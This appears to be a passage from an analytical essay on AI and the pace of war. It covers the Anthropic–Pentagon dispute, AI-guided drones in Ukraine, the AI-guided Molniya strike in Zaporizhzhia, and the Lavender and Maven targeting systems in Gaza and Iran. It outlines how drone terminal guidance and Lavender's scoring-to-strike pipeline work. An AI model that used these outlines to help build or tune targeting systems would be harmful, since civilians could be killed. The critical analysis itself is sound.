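The simplest objection is that the companies profit from their own advice. Karp admitted that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" but maintained that its interests and America's were "fundamentally aligned". Brose gave a more useful example in 2020, saying that the government would rather pay $1 billion for a product and leave the company a 2.5 percent profit than pay $400 million and leave it 20 percent. If the cheaper product works, both sides gain from the second deal, because taxpayers save $600 million and the company's profit rises from $25 million to $80 million.

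Anduril needs large orders soon. Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* reports that the company expected revenue of about $4.3 billion in 2026, losses of about $1 billion, and no profit until 2030. Arguing for urgency helps a company in that position, whether or not the threat is urgent. The Washington Times reported that Scale AI, which also sells to the Pentagon, argued in January 2026 that advantage would come from "accelerated decision-making" and called the new style of fighting "agentic warfare".

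Hartung (2025), a longtime critic of the arms industry, rejected the larger goal of Karp and Zamiska's book, writing that a national purpose should not be "a supposedly more efficient way to build killing machines". In the copy published by Common Dreams as *Big Tech Warmongers*, he tied this goal to an outdated quest for global dominance. The word "supposedly" is fair, because when Anduril introduced its software for coordinating robots in 2023, Defense One noted that the technology had mostly been used in experiments and had seen only limited use in combat. The companies publish far more about their products' speed than about the products' error rates.

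Others object that this puts speed ahead of judgment. *Anduril’s Lattice Is Now the Army’s Drone-Killing Brain*, an article from the Ohio news site Free Press, reports that Anduril advertises Lattice as faster than human decision loops, and says that the software shortens or replaces the time for thought between detecting a target and killing it. Using it to shoot down a small drone a few seconds away is no more alarming than using the Phalanx gun. The objection is stronger if the Army later uses the same software against targets that are not about to hit anyone.

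### Officers on both sides

Military writers disagree on the same question. Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think the promise of human control will fail in an intense war. They compare officers who approve a machine's proposals to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, she hides unwrapped chocolates in her hat, and her supervisor, seeing none, orders the belt sped up further.

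Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to cheat in three ways. Officers may approve many proposals in one bundle, accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Each shortcut leaves the decisions to the machine while everyone pretends that officers are making them. It also makes the system less predictable. Drawing on Perrow's theory of normal accidents, Hill and Gerras argue that a desperate person in the loop can add new errors, whereas Scharre thought that a person there would keep errors from spreading. Hill and Gerras consider machines that kill without approval "probably inevitable", and suggest that a machine designed to weigh the risk to people might choose more humanely than an exhausted officer.

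The companies' account of overload is convincing, but their conclusion depends on nobody being able to slow the pace. That is true when missiles are arriving, but in a bombing campaign the attacker sets the pace and can propose fewer targets.

Lieutenant General Milford Beagle, who commanded the Army's Combined Arms Center, argued against this view in *Faster Wars, Smarter Minds* (Beagle, 2025). He accepted that war was outpacing human thought, but argued that technology could not make up for a failure to educate people and that AI should "enhance, not replace, human judgment". He offered modest evidence from one group of noncommissioned officers, whose average score on a test of data skills rose from 62 to 92 percent after training. This shows that soldiers can learn to work with data, but not that they would question a machine in combat.

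In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, a chapter from a Defense Department institute in Hawaii, Filler (2026) was less worried about runaway machines than about commanders who use machines as an excuse to give up responsibility. This concern is a good reply to the companies' promise of accountability, because a commander can remain legally responsible and still stop thinking. In *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter*, Andy Owen, a former British intelligence officer, went further and called for slower technological progress, arguing that people cannot yet predict the risks. His proposal is open to Karp's objection that rivals might carry on.

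In 2026 the Pentagon's leadership was firmly on the side of speed, as Hegseth's January strategy had made clear.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The following month, a dispute over autonomous weapons broke out between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic had supported American forces since June 2024 and was the first company of its kind to put models on the government's classified networks. It wanted to keep its bans on using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

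Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, to agree. He threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" or force it to comply under the Defense Production Act if it refused, according to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the second treats it as essential to them.

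The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. After Hegseth announced the designation, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that, as far as the company knew, its two limits had not affected any government mission.

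If both statements were true, the dispute was about who sets the limits. The Pentagon argues that elected governments make the law and that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful wartime operation. But "lawful" is a loose limit, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. Anthropic argues that a manufacturer may know better than its customer when a product is unsafe. It said that current models were not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger American troops and civilians.

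Anthropic objected that current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but it did not oppose such weapons in principle. Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making them more reliable. In its statements of February 27 and March 5, the company did not mention the danger that two reliable autonomous weapons might provoke each other.

The Pentagon confirmed the designation in a letter on March 4. The next day, Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court, and that the designation covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. He also offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during a transition. The Pentagon had meanwhile announced a deal with OpenAI, which gave it another supplier.

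The war against Iran began the day after the dispute reached a crisis. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the investment firm a16z, argued that a government ready to fight over nuclear weapons could not treat the next superweapon as ordinary private property. By that reasoning, the state would have power over every leading AI company, including those that want to move faster than it does.

Amodei agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and he was proud that Claude helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. His limits would keep Claude out of weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved, but would not stop it from helping a headquarters plan more strikes in a day than its officers could examine carefully.

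## The war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the first war in which both sides used drones by the million. By 2026 the main offensives were advancing less than 100 meters a day, although Allen and Husain had expected automation to make fighting faster and more decisive.

### Drones by the million

Ukraine built about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Ukraine's top commander said Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026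 (Kyiv Post, *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*, 2026). Most of these figures, including the Russian one, come from Ukrainian officials, so they show only the rough scale of production.

Just Security describes Ukraine's FPV drones, which cost $300 to $400 each, as a partial solution to a shortage of artillery shells. Slow decision-making by soldiers was not the reason Ukraine adopted them. The drones have since become the main cause of death on the battlefield. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) cites estimates that drones cause over 90 percent of Russian casualties. It puts those casualties at 1.4 million killed, wounded and missing by June 2026.

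CSIS also measured how far the front moved in several offensives.

| Offensive | Distance | Average advance per day |
|---|---|---|
| Opening phases of the war, 2022 | Varied | 3,000 to more than 7,000 m |
| Russia, Avdiivka to Pokrovsk, February 2024 to January 2026 | 50 km | 70 m |
| Russia, toward Kostiantynivka, August 2025 to June 2026 | 16 km | 50 m |
| Russia, toward Sloviansk, December 2025 to June 2026 | 15 km | 90 m |
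| Ukraine, near Oleksandrivka, January to June 2026 | 12 km | 90 m |

In 2025 Russia captured over 5,600 square kilometers, nearly 1 percent of Ukraine, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysis shows Russia made most territorial gains in 2025 since first year* (2026). It did worse in 2026, when CSIS found a net Russian loss of about 400 square kilometers in April and May, and the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front, found another in October (Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*).

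The front moved so little in November that observers disagreed about which side had gained ground. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that ISW recorded a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometers. But *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) reports that Ukraine regained 88 square kilometers and that Russia lost ground overall. Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month.

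### Why more automation did not speed up the war

Drones can kill soldiers but cannot hold territory, so capturing ground still requires people to cross a drone-watched "kill zone" that CSIS puts at 20 to 40 kilometers wide. A soldier who walks 20 kilometers at 4 kilometers an hour is exposed for five hours. If a drone crew takes ten minutes to reach him after spotting him, cutting that to one minute does little to change his chances of survival.

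Attackers have responded by spreading out. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, said that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 men early in the war but had since shrunk to two to four, according to Charter 97's *Украина резко нарастила производство FPV-дронов* (2026). Such groups can slip between enemy positions, but they are too small to exploit a gap in the line. Drones also attack the roads behind the front. According to ISW, a Ukrainian serviceman said in mid-2025 that two or three vehicles were being lost each day on one highway near Pokrovsk, which forced soldiers to carry supplies on foot.

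Drones are only part of the explanation. CSIS also blames minefields, fortifications, poor Russian training and corruption. It dates the defenders' advantage to 2023, when Ukraine made less than a tenth as many drones as it was making by mid-2026.

The war casts doubt on one of Allen and Husain's premises, that slow decisions limit armies more than shortages do. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) estimated that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500. A brigade with 500 would gain more from another 2,000 drones than from software that picks targets faster.

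The figures also allow a rough test of Chen's singularity, the point at which commanders can no longer keep up. Ukraine reported more than 257,000 drone hits in October 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026). That is about 345 an hour, far too many for one headquarters to approve. But the front is more than 1,000 kilometers long, so this comes to about eight hits per kilometer per day, and thousands of pilots and officers share the work. People have kept up because most attacks do not depend on one another. A stronger test of Chen's prediction would be an army trying to make thousands of drones act as a single force.

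### Jamming and the last stretch

Both armies have moved toward autonomy mainly because of jamming. An FPV pilot usually sends commands and receives video by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the commands or the pilot's screen fills with static.

A drone is most likely to lose its pilot's signal near the target. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a pilot is 10 kilometers from a tank carrying a jammer, and both transmitters are equally powerful, the pilot's signal and the jammer's noise are equally strong when the drone is halfway there. When the drone is one kilometer from the tank, the noise is 81 times stronger than the signal, and at 100 meters it is almost 10,000 times stronger. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

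When jamming cuts the radio link to a drone, faster reflexes do not help its pilot. One remedy is a fiber-optic cable that unreels behind the drone and carries signals that radio jammers cannot affect. Another is to program the target's coordinates before launch, though this works only if the target stays put. A third is terminal guidance, in which software on the drone steers it over the last stretch. The cable's popularity is good evidence that reaction time was not the main problem, because a drone on a cable still reacts no faster than its pilot.

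Terminal guidance typically works as follows:

1. The pilot flies toward the front and searches the video for a target.
2. The pilot decides that an object, such as a truck, belongs to the enemy and is worth attacking, and marks it on the screen.
3. The software stores the object's appearance and looks for the same pattern in each new frame of video.
4. When the truck drifts to the left of the drone's path, the software steers left, and it repeats this correction many times a second.
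5. If the radio link fails, the software keeps steering until the drone hits the truck or loses sight of it.

A person still decides whether to attack, what to attack and when. Once the drone locks on, the software steers it and the person can no longer call off the attack. A drone that locks on from 500 meters away and flies at 100 kilometers an hour arrives 18 seconds later. The NATO officer who steered a bomb away from a church in 1999 needed a working link. The software could also lose a targeted truck behind smoke and lock onto a similar one.

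Some newer drones automate more of the attack. CSIS describes the Hornet, a one-way attack drone that costs about $6,000 and flies up to 150 kilometers. Its software identifies Russian targets in live video, tries to recognize decoys by their shape, surface and heat, and guides the final dive. CSIS notes that the onboard AI needs no satellite connection, which an enemy could jam.

*Ukranian Drones*, a report on semiautonomous weapons in the war, found that these were far less common than drones under full human control, which caused most battlefield wounds. Designers had automated some steps, but no publicly known drone automated all of them.

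Reaction time matters much more for shooting down drones. The same argument was made long ago for the Phalanx gun, a much more expensive weapon than an interceptor drone. According to a New York Times report reposted in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026), Ukraine first deployed piloted interceptor drones in August 2025, and by June 2026 AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones. That is a small number compared with the 100,000 interceptors that the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says the country made in 2025.

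### The strike of July 6, 2026

On July 6, 2026, a Molniya, a small Russian drone, flew toward a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. On August 24, The New York Times published an investigation of the attack, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), which relied on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that had examined the wreckage.

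They said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, where its software would choose the exact target, most likely a propane tank. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the account point by point and shows that the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Russian Molniya drones carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer able to run AI | Times reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what they were |
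| Nobody was steering the drones by radio | Ukrainian investigators found cameras but no antennas, and said that none of the group of about six was transmitting |
| The drones navigated by landmarks | Ukrainian officials said they had found terrain images on the unencrypted computer |
| Software chose the final target | Ukrainian officials said the code showed which objects the drone could recognize and attack |
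| The drone that killed the three civilians worked in this way | Investigators examined its wreckage, but the article does not show it |

The computer alone proves little about targeting, since a drone could use it only to navigate. The code is the crucial evidence, but the public has only a description of it from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. Their account is probably right, since it is detailed and fits the physical evidence. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths.

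Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, wrote that the drones were "completely beyond the control" of their operators. Nobody could redirect or recall them after launch, but people had chosen the gas station and trained the software to look for civilian fuel tanks. Rebecca Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) presents the strike as a case of armed AI escaping its users' constraints, which blurs the difference between a drone that cannot be recalled and one that departs from its task. Moffett argues that treating all such tanks as targets is probably a war crime, and that the people who gave the drones their task are responsible.

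According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and never reached its target. The software did not choose to attack the three people, either. A human pilot could also have failed to get around the building, though one who saw people running might have turned away.

This attack did not require machine speed, because the propane tank was stationary and the operators had as long as they liked to study the gas station. The software offered resistance to jamming and possibly better aim than preset coordinates, and it left Ukraine no pilot to hunt down.

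### Earlier "firsts"

Several earlier attacks have been called the first by an autonomous weapon. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that fighters in Libya had been attacked in 2020 with weapons including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can attack without a link to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that ten quadcopters instructed to destroy everything they encountered flew toward the front near Bakhmut around mid-2024 and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarizes a *New Scientist* report, treats his account as confirmation that such a test took place. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the subject, since he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors and wants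 Ukraine to drop its ban on fully autonomous targeting.

If his account is true, the Zaporizhzhia strike was not the first fatal attack by a self-targeting weapon, or even the first in this war. That would not contradict Bondar's claim, which she limited to Russian drones and civilian deaths. Which attack was first also depends on how "self-targeting" is defined, since the Harpy in Scharre's 2016 comparison also picked its own targets.

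The strike was still a sign of what both armies were trying to build. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, said that his country was testing self-targeting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, where nobody had reported deaths from them. Ukraine's official ban on autonomous targeting may therefore be weaker than it sounds, or may not cover tests.

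### Speed as adaptation

In the contest over jamming, "speed" also came to mean how quickly an army can change its weapons after the enemy finds a way to stop them. This process is an OODA loop too, but each cycle takes weeks or months. Soldiers notice that their drones are failing, engineers work out why and write new software or fit a different radio, and crews try the result at the front.

Suppose each new drone radio works for six weeks before the enemy learns to jam it. If engineers then need two weeks to produce a replacement, their drones work for six weeks out of every eight, or 75 percent of the time. If they need 12 weeks, the drones work for six weeks out of every 18, or 33 percent of the time. The faster engineers more than double the time their army's drones work, without speeding up any decision in combat.

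Terminal guidance is partly an attempt to escape this race, because a drone that needs no radio link in the last part of its flight has no link to jam. The enemy can still try to fool the drone's camera, and the Hornet's decoy-recognition software suggests that this is already happening.

Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, pointed out in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon can do a week after an army receives it. But military institutions expect to set rules for equipment, buy it and then maintain it for years. Physical changes take longer. Ukraine needed most of a year to go from its first piloted interceptors to AI-driven ones, though this was still faster than Replicator, which took two years to field a few hundred systems.

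This speed gives some support to defense companies' case for faster procurement, but much less to the idea that machines should decide who dies, because people make most of the decisions in this cycle. Changing a drone's software every few weeks also leaves little time for testing.

### Refutation or early stage

The war can be read as refuting hyperwar. Despite millions of drones, advances have resembled those of the First World War. Pilots, infantry and recruits still matter a great deal, although Allen and Husain expected population to count for less. By CSIS's estimate, Russia was losing 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers a month in 2026 while recruiting about 27,000, and its offensives stalled. Neither side found a way to use fast strikes to win the war quickly.

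On the other reading, Ukraine is an early stage of hyperwar. People still make most of the decisions, but engineers have been automating them one at a time, including steering, recognizing targets and, in some tests, choosing targets. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for every Ukrainian casualty in the first half of 2026, up from two or three for much of the war, and attributes much of this to drones, including AI-enabled ones. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that Ukraine's General Staff listed "large-scale battlefield automation" among its answers to Russia's growing drone production.

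The second reading is right that the war has not tested hyperwar as originally defined. But it risks becoming impossible to disprove, since supporters can call any slow war an early stage. The casualty ratio does not support this reading either, because CSIS does not separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary piloted drones. The war has tested a more modest prediction, that each step toward automation would make war faster and more decisive, and so far the evidence is against it. Automation might yet break the stalemate, for example if one side's interceptors cleared the sky of enemy drones while its own kept flying, but that would be due as much to better defenses as to faster decisions.

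### A poor test of flash war

The war provides much less evidence about flash war, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting. If a faulty Russian drone attacks a Ukrainian truck, it adds one attack to thousands, and no government has to decide whether the attack means war. The same error between two countries at peace could start a crisis.

Most of the autonomous drones in Ukraine also lack the feedback that a flash war requires. A target such as a gas tank cannot respond to an attack, and a typical attack drone keeps flying toward its target even when an interceptor is chasing it. Mako worries that rival swarms could cause a "flash crash" on the battlefield, but nobody has publicly documented two swarms reacting to each other in Ukraine.

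An incident on the war's border offers slightly better evidence. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, a NATO member, and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Poland asked to consult its allies, and no wider fighting followed. But pilots and commanders decided to fire, so the incident shows that governments can contain a clash when people have time to think, which writers on flash war had never denied.

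Ukraine's long-range strikes are also relevant to Laird's scenario, in which attacks on a nuclear power's forces frighten it into using its most powerful weapons. CSIS lists Ukrainka Air Base, a home of Russia's strategic bombers more than 6,000 kilometers from Kyiv, among the places Ukraine has attacked. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But its leaders had time to assess the damage, and they knew that Ukraine could not destroy the rest of Russia's nuclear forces. In a war with the United States, they could not be as sure that those forces would survive.

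## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and in the 2026 Iran war

In Ukraine, people usually picked the target and software steered some drones over the last stretch of their flight. In the Israeli and American air campaigns in Gaza and Iran, software helped pick the targets, and people approved them and ordered the strikes. These programs are decision-support systems that cannot fire a weapon, so most proposals to restrict autonomous weapons would not cover them. Critics worried that the programs could propose targets faster than officers could examine them.

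### From data to strike in Gaza

Israel began bombing Gaza on October 7, 2023, after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. Two Israeli targeting programs later became well known, Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) for buildings and Lavender for people.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests which structures an analyst should examine for links to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024), citing press reports, says Gospel's lists include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that Israel attacks to shock residents into putting pressure on Hamas. Much of this information came from a November 2023 investigation by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Common Dreams reported at the time that they had interviewed seven current and former intelligence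 officials.

Much more is known about Lavender, mainly from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the same outlets. Six intelligence officers described how the military went from data to a strike on a suspected junior fighter:

1. Staff gave the program data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The program learned which features these people shared. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples for a similar machine, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
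3. It looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated nearly everyone from 1 to 100.
4. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target.
5. An officer checked that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.
6. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when the man entered his family's home.
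7. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a preset limit, at times 15 or 20 for one junior fighter, and chose a weapon, usually an unguided bomb.
8. The air force bombed the house.

Israeli commanders made the deadliest choices before Lavender produced any names. They decided to target junior fighters, attack them at home and accept many civilian deaths. But they could hardly have carried out this policy without software. In earlier wars, an officer had to cross-check evidence on each person before an assassination, which was practical for a few dozen senior militants but not for tens of thousands of people.

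### Twenty seconds and 10 percent

Critics often quote three of Abraham's figures, some better supported than others. Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer identified as B. said this was the peak, and that the number changed whenever somebody moved the threshold.

B. was describing his own work when he gave the figure of 20 seconds of review per target. Other officers confirmed that the military required only a check of the target's sex before considering the expected civilian deaths.

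The error rate of about 10 percent comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff reviewed several hundred randomly chosen names by hand and agreed with Lavender on 90 percent of them. The military then let officers rely on Lavender's lists.

Chance could not have distorted that result much. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people. A bigger problem is that the result holds only for the threshold the staff tested. Most people in Gaza were civilians, so a slightly looser threshold can add many of them to the list. If 30,000 of the 2.3 million people were fighters and the program found 27,000 of them, also marking 1 in every 1,000 other people would add about 2,300 civilians, and 8 percent of the list would be wrong. Marking 1 in 100 would add about 22,700, and 46 percent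 would be wrong. B. said the military lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets.

Checking that a target was male could not catch many of these mistakes because, according to B., most involved a fighter who had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

B.'s numbers don't quite fit the explanation that checks lasted 20 seconds because the software was too fast for people. He said he checked dozens of targets a day, and 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. A team of 100 officers working 12-hour days could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about 15 days.

 

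Another officer said nobody wanted to invest manpower and time in a junior militant. The check was therefore short at least partly by choice, under pressure from superiors who kept demanding more targets.

### The denial and later findings

The Israeli military rejects most of this account. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that the military told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the military says that an analyst must independently examine every suggestion, a second officer must approve the target, and a commander must then weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike separately.

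These rules would forbid both the cursory check and the fixed allowance of civilian deaths that the six officers described from their own work. But the statement describes what the rules require, and gives no figures on how long analysts spend on a suggestion or how many they reject.

In November 2023 the Israeli military also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. In a lecture earlier that year, the head of Unit 8200's AI center described a program that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants, but insisted that humans make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes this program was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Rating people in this way goes beyond storing and connecting records.

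Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does. It could not establish when or where officers used any of the programs, or how they combined them with other intelligence. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said he wants at least three sources for a claim based only on testimony. By that standard, the figure of 37,000 is well supported but the exact figure of 20 seconds is not. He also said that The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20 civilians.

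He told GIJN that some of his sources were whistleblowers, while others spoke openly because they thought the military's actions were justified. B. partly defended Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Their differing motives make it less likely that the officers invented the procedure to discredit the military.

### Maven in the war against Iran

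The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of a Pentagon project nearly a decade old. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder, summarizing The Washington Post and The Guardian, reported that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. It also recommended weapons, taking stockpiles into account, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

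Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". He said the tools helped leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). His argument for speed is the popular version of Boyd's OODA loop.

The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. By the White House's count, American forces had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven. The coalition attacked 152 targets on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, so the 2026 total is closer to seven times that number, if "target" means the same thing in both counts.

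It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, so its central role is a reasonable assumption but not an established fact. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) credits Maven with supporting almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but "supporting" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map. Planners also had years before the war to list fixed sites in Iran. The later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day is better evidence of fast targeting, since planners had presumably begun to exhaust their first lists by then.

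According to an opinion article in Rudaw, a Kurdish outlet, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that 50 to 100 analysts needed six months to target 1,000 sites for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks for the Iran war. If that person worked 12 hours a day, each target got about ten minutes of work, compared with 50 to 100 hours in 2003. Sankar was praising a product that his company sells, but the product's critics fear this same drop in the time people spend on each target.

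### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation.

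Most of what is known comes from leaks. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the unpublished review blamed old intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates the finding, because AI was one of several causes cited. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports a contrary view from its own sources. The site had been part of a military base, but newer images showed that the school had its own walls and entrance.

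The reported failures had different connections to speed:

| Reported failure | Connection to speed |
|---|---|
| The site stayed on the target list for years after an American intelligence warning | None. There was plenty of time to remove it |
| Planners relied on old satellite images | Possible. Comparing them with new ones takes time |
| Officials ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence | Direct. Sources told CNN that the reason was "expediency" |
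| The Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians | Indirect. Fewer people had to check more targets |
| Staff relied too much on AI | Unclear until the Pentagon publishes its review |

A July letter by Senator Kaine's office (2026) reports the first failure, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports the alerts. The staff cuts may have mattered as much as any software. Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) found that the Pentagon had started a program in 2022 to map where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

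Minab is thus a mixed example of the danger of machine speed. The error was years old and went uncorrected in a fast campaign. Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, who had minutes to act and thought they were under attack, the planners were preparing a strike for a day the United States had chosen.

### Approval without time to judge

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure. The argument is that an officer controls a strike only if she could discover a good reason to refuse it. She may need to look at recent images, find out who lives in the building or question the source. If targets arrive too quickly for that, she will approve nearly all of them, and removing her from the process would change hardly any strikes. Human control can therefore disappear even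 when a person remains formally in the loop and no autonomous weapon is involved.

B.'s account of Gaza fits this description closely. He said he served only as "a stamp of approval". What he described also resembles the shortcuts that Hill and Gerras predicted overloaded officers would take.

A simple test of human review would be how many of the wrong targets officers reject. If 10 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, rejecting eight of those ten would prevent most of the errors, but rejecting none would prevent no errors, however long the officers took. Neither military is known to have published such figures.

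Time is not enough by itself, though. Even with an hour to review the Minab target, a reviewer who had only the old file would have had little reason to doubt it. The reviewer would also have needed current information and superiors who would listen to a warning.

The IDF's reply to the whole argument is that software does the sorting, which lets people concentrate on verification. This is sound in principle. Consider an analyst who works ten hours a day and completes two targets, spending four hours gathering data on each and one hour judging it. If software cuts the gathering to six minutes, her commanders decide whether she keeps to two targets and judges each for almost five hours, or processes 50 and judges each for six minutes.

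According to the officers, commanders wanted large numbers of targets in Gaza. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that AI could make analysts more accurate, but attributes the hurried reviews to pressure to produce targets, fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to trust a computer's output too much).

After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reported that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person. Such a check is the best evidence that AI could protect civilians. It would take seconds and might well have saved the school, whose location was public, but nobody seems to have run one in time.

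Lawrence Lewis, whose 2018 study for CNA had defended human control at earlier stages, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody checks the results afterward. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) checked the results of early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, although the software has changed a great deal since then.

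### From accidents between rivals to harm to civilians

Velez-Green and Scharre had imagined two rivals whose machines provoke each other. In Gaza and Iran, the public argument was about one side's software and the civilians killed in that side's strikes. This harm required no enemy machine or feedback between machines, and Lavender could cause it even when it worked as its operators expected.

Scharre's idea of damage potential fits these wars better than flash war does, because a flaw in one rating program could wrongly put thousands of people on a target list.

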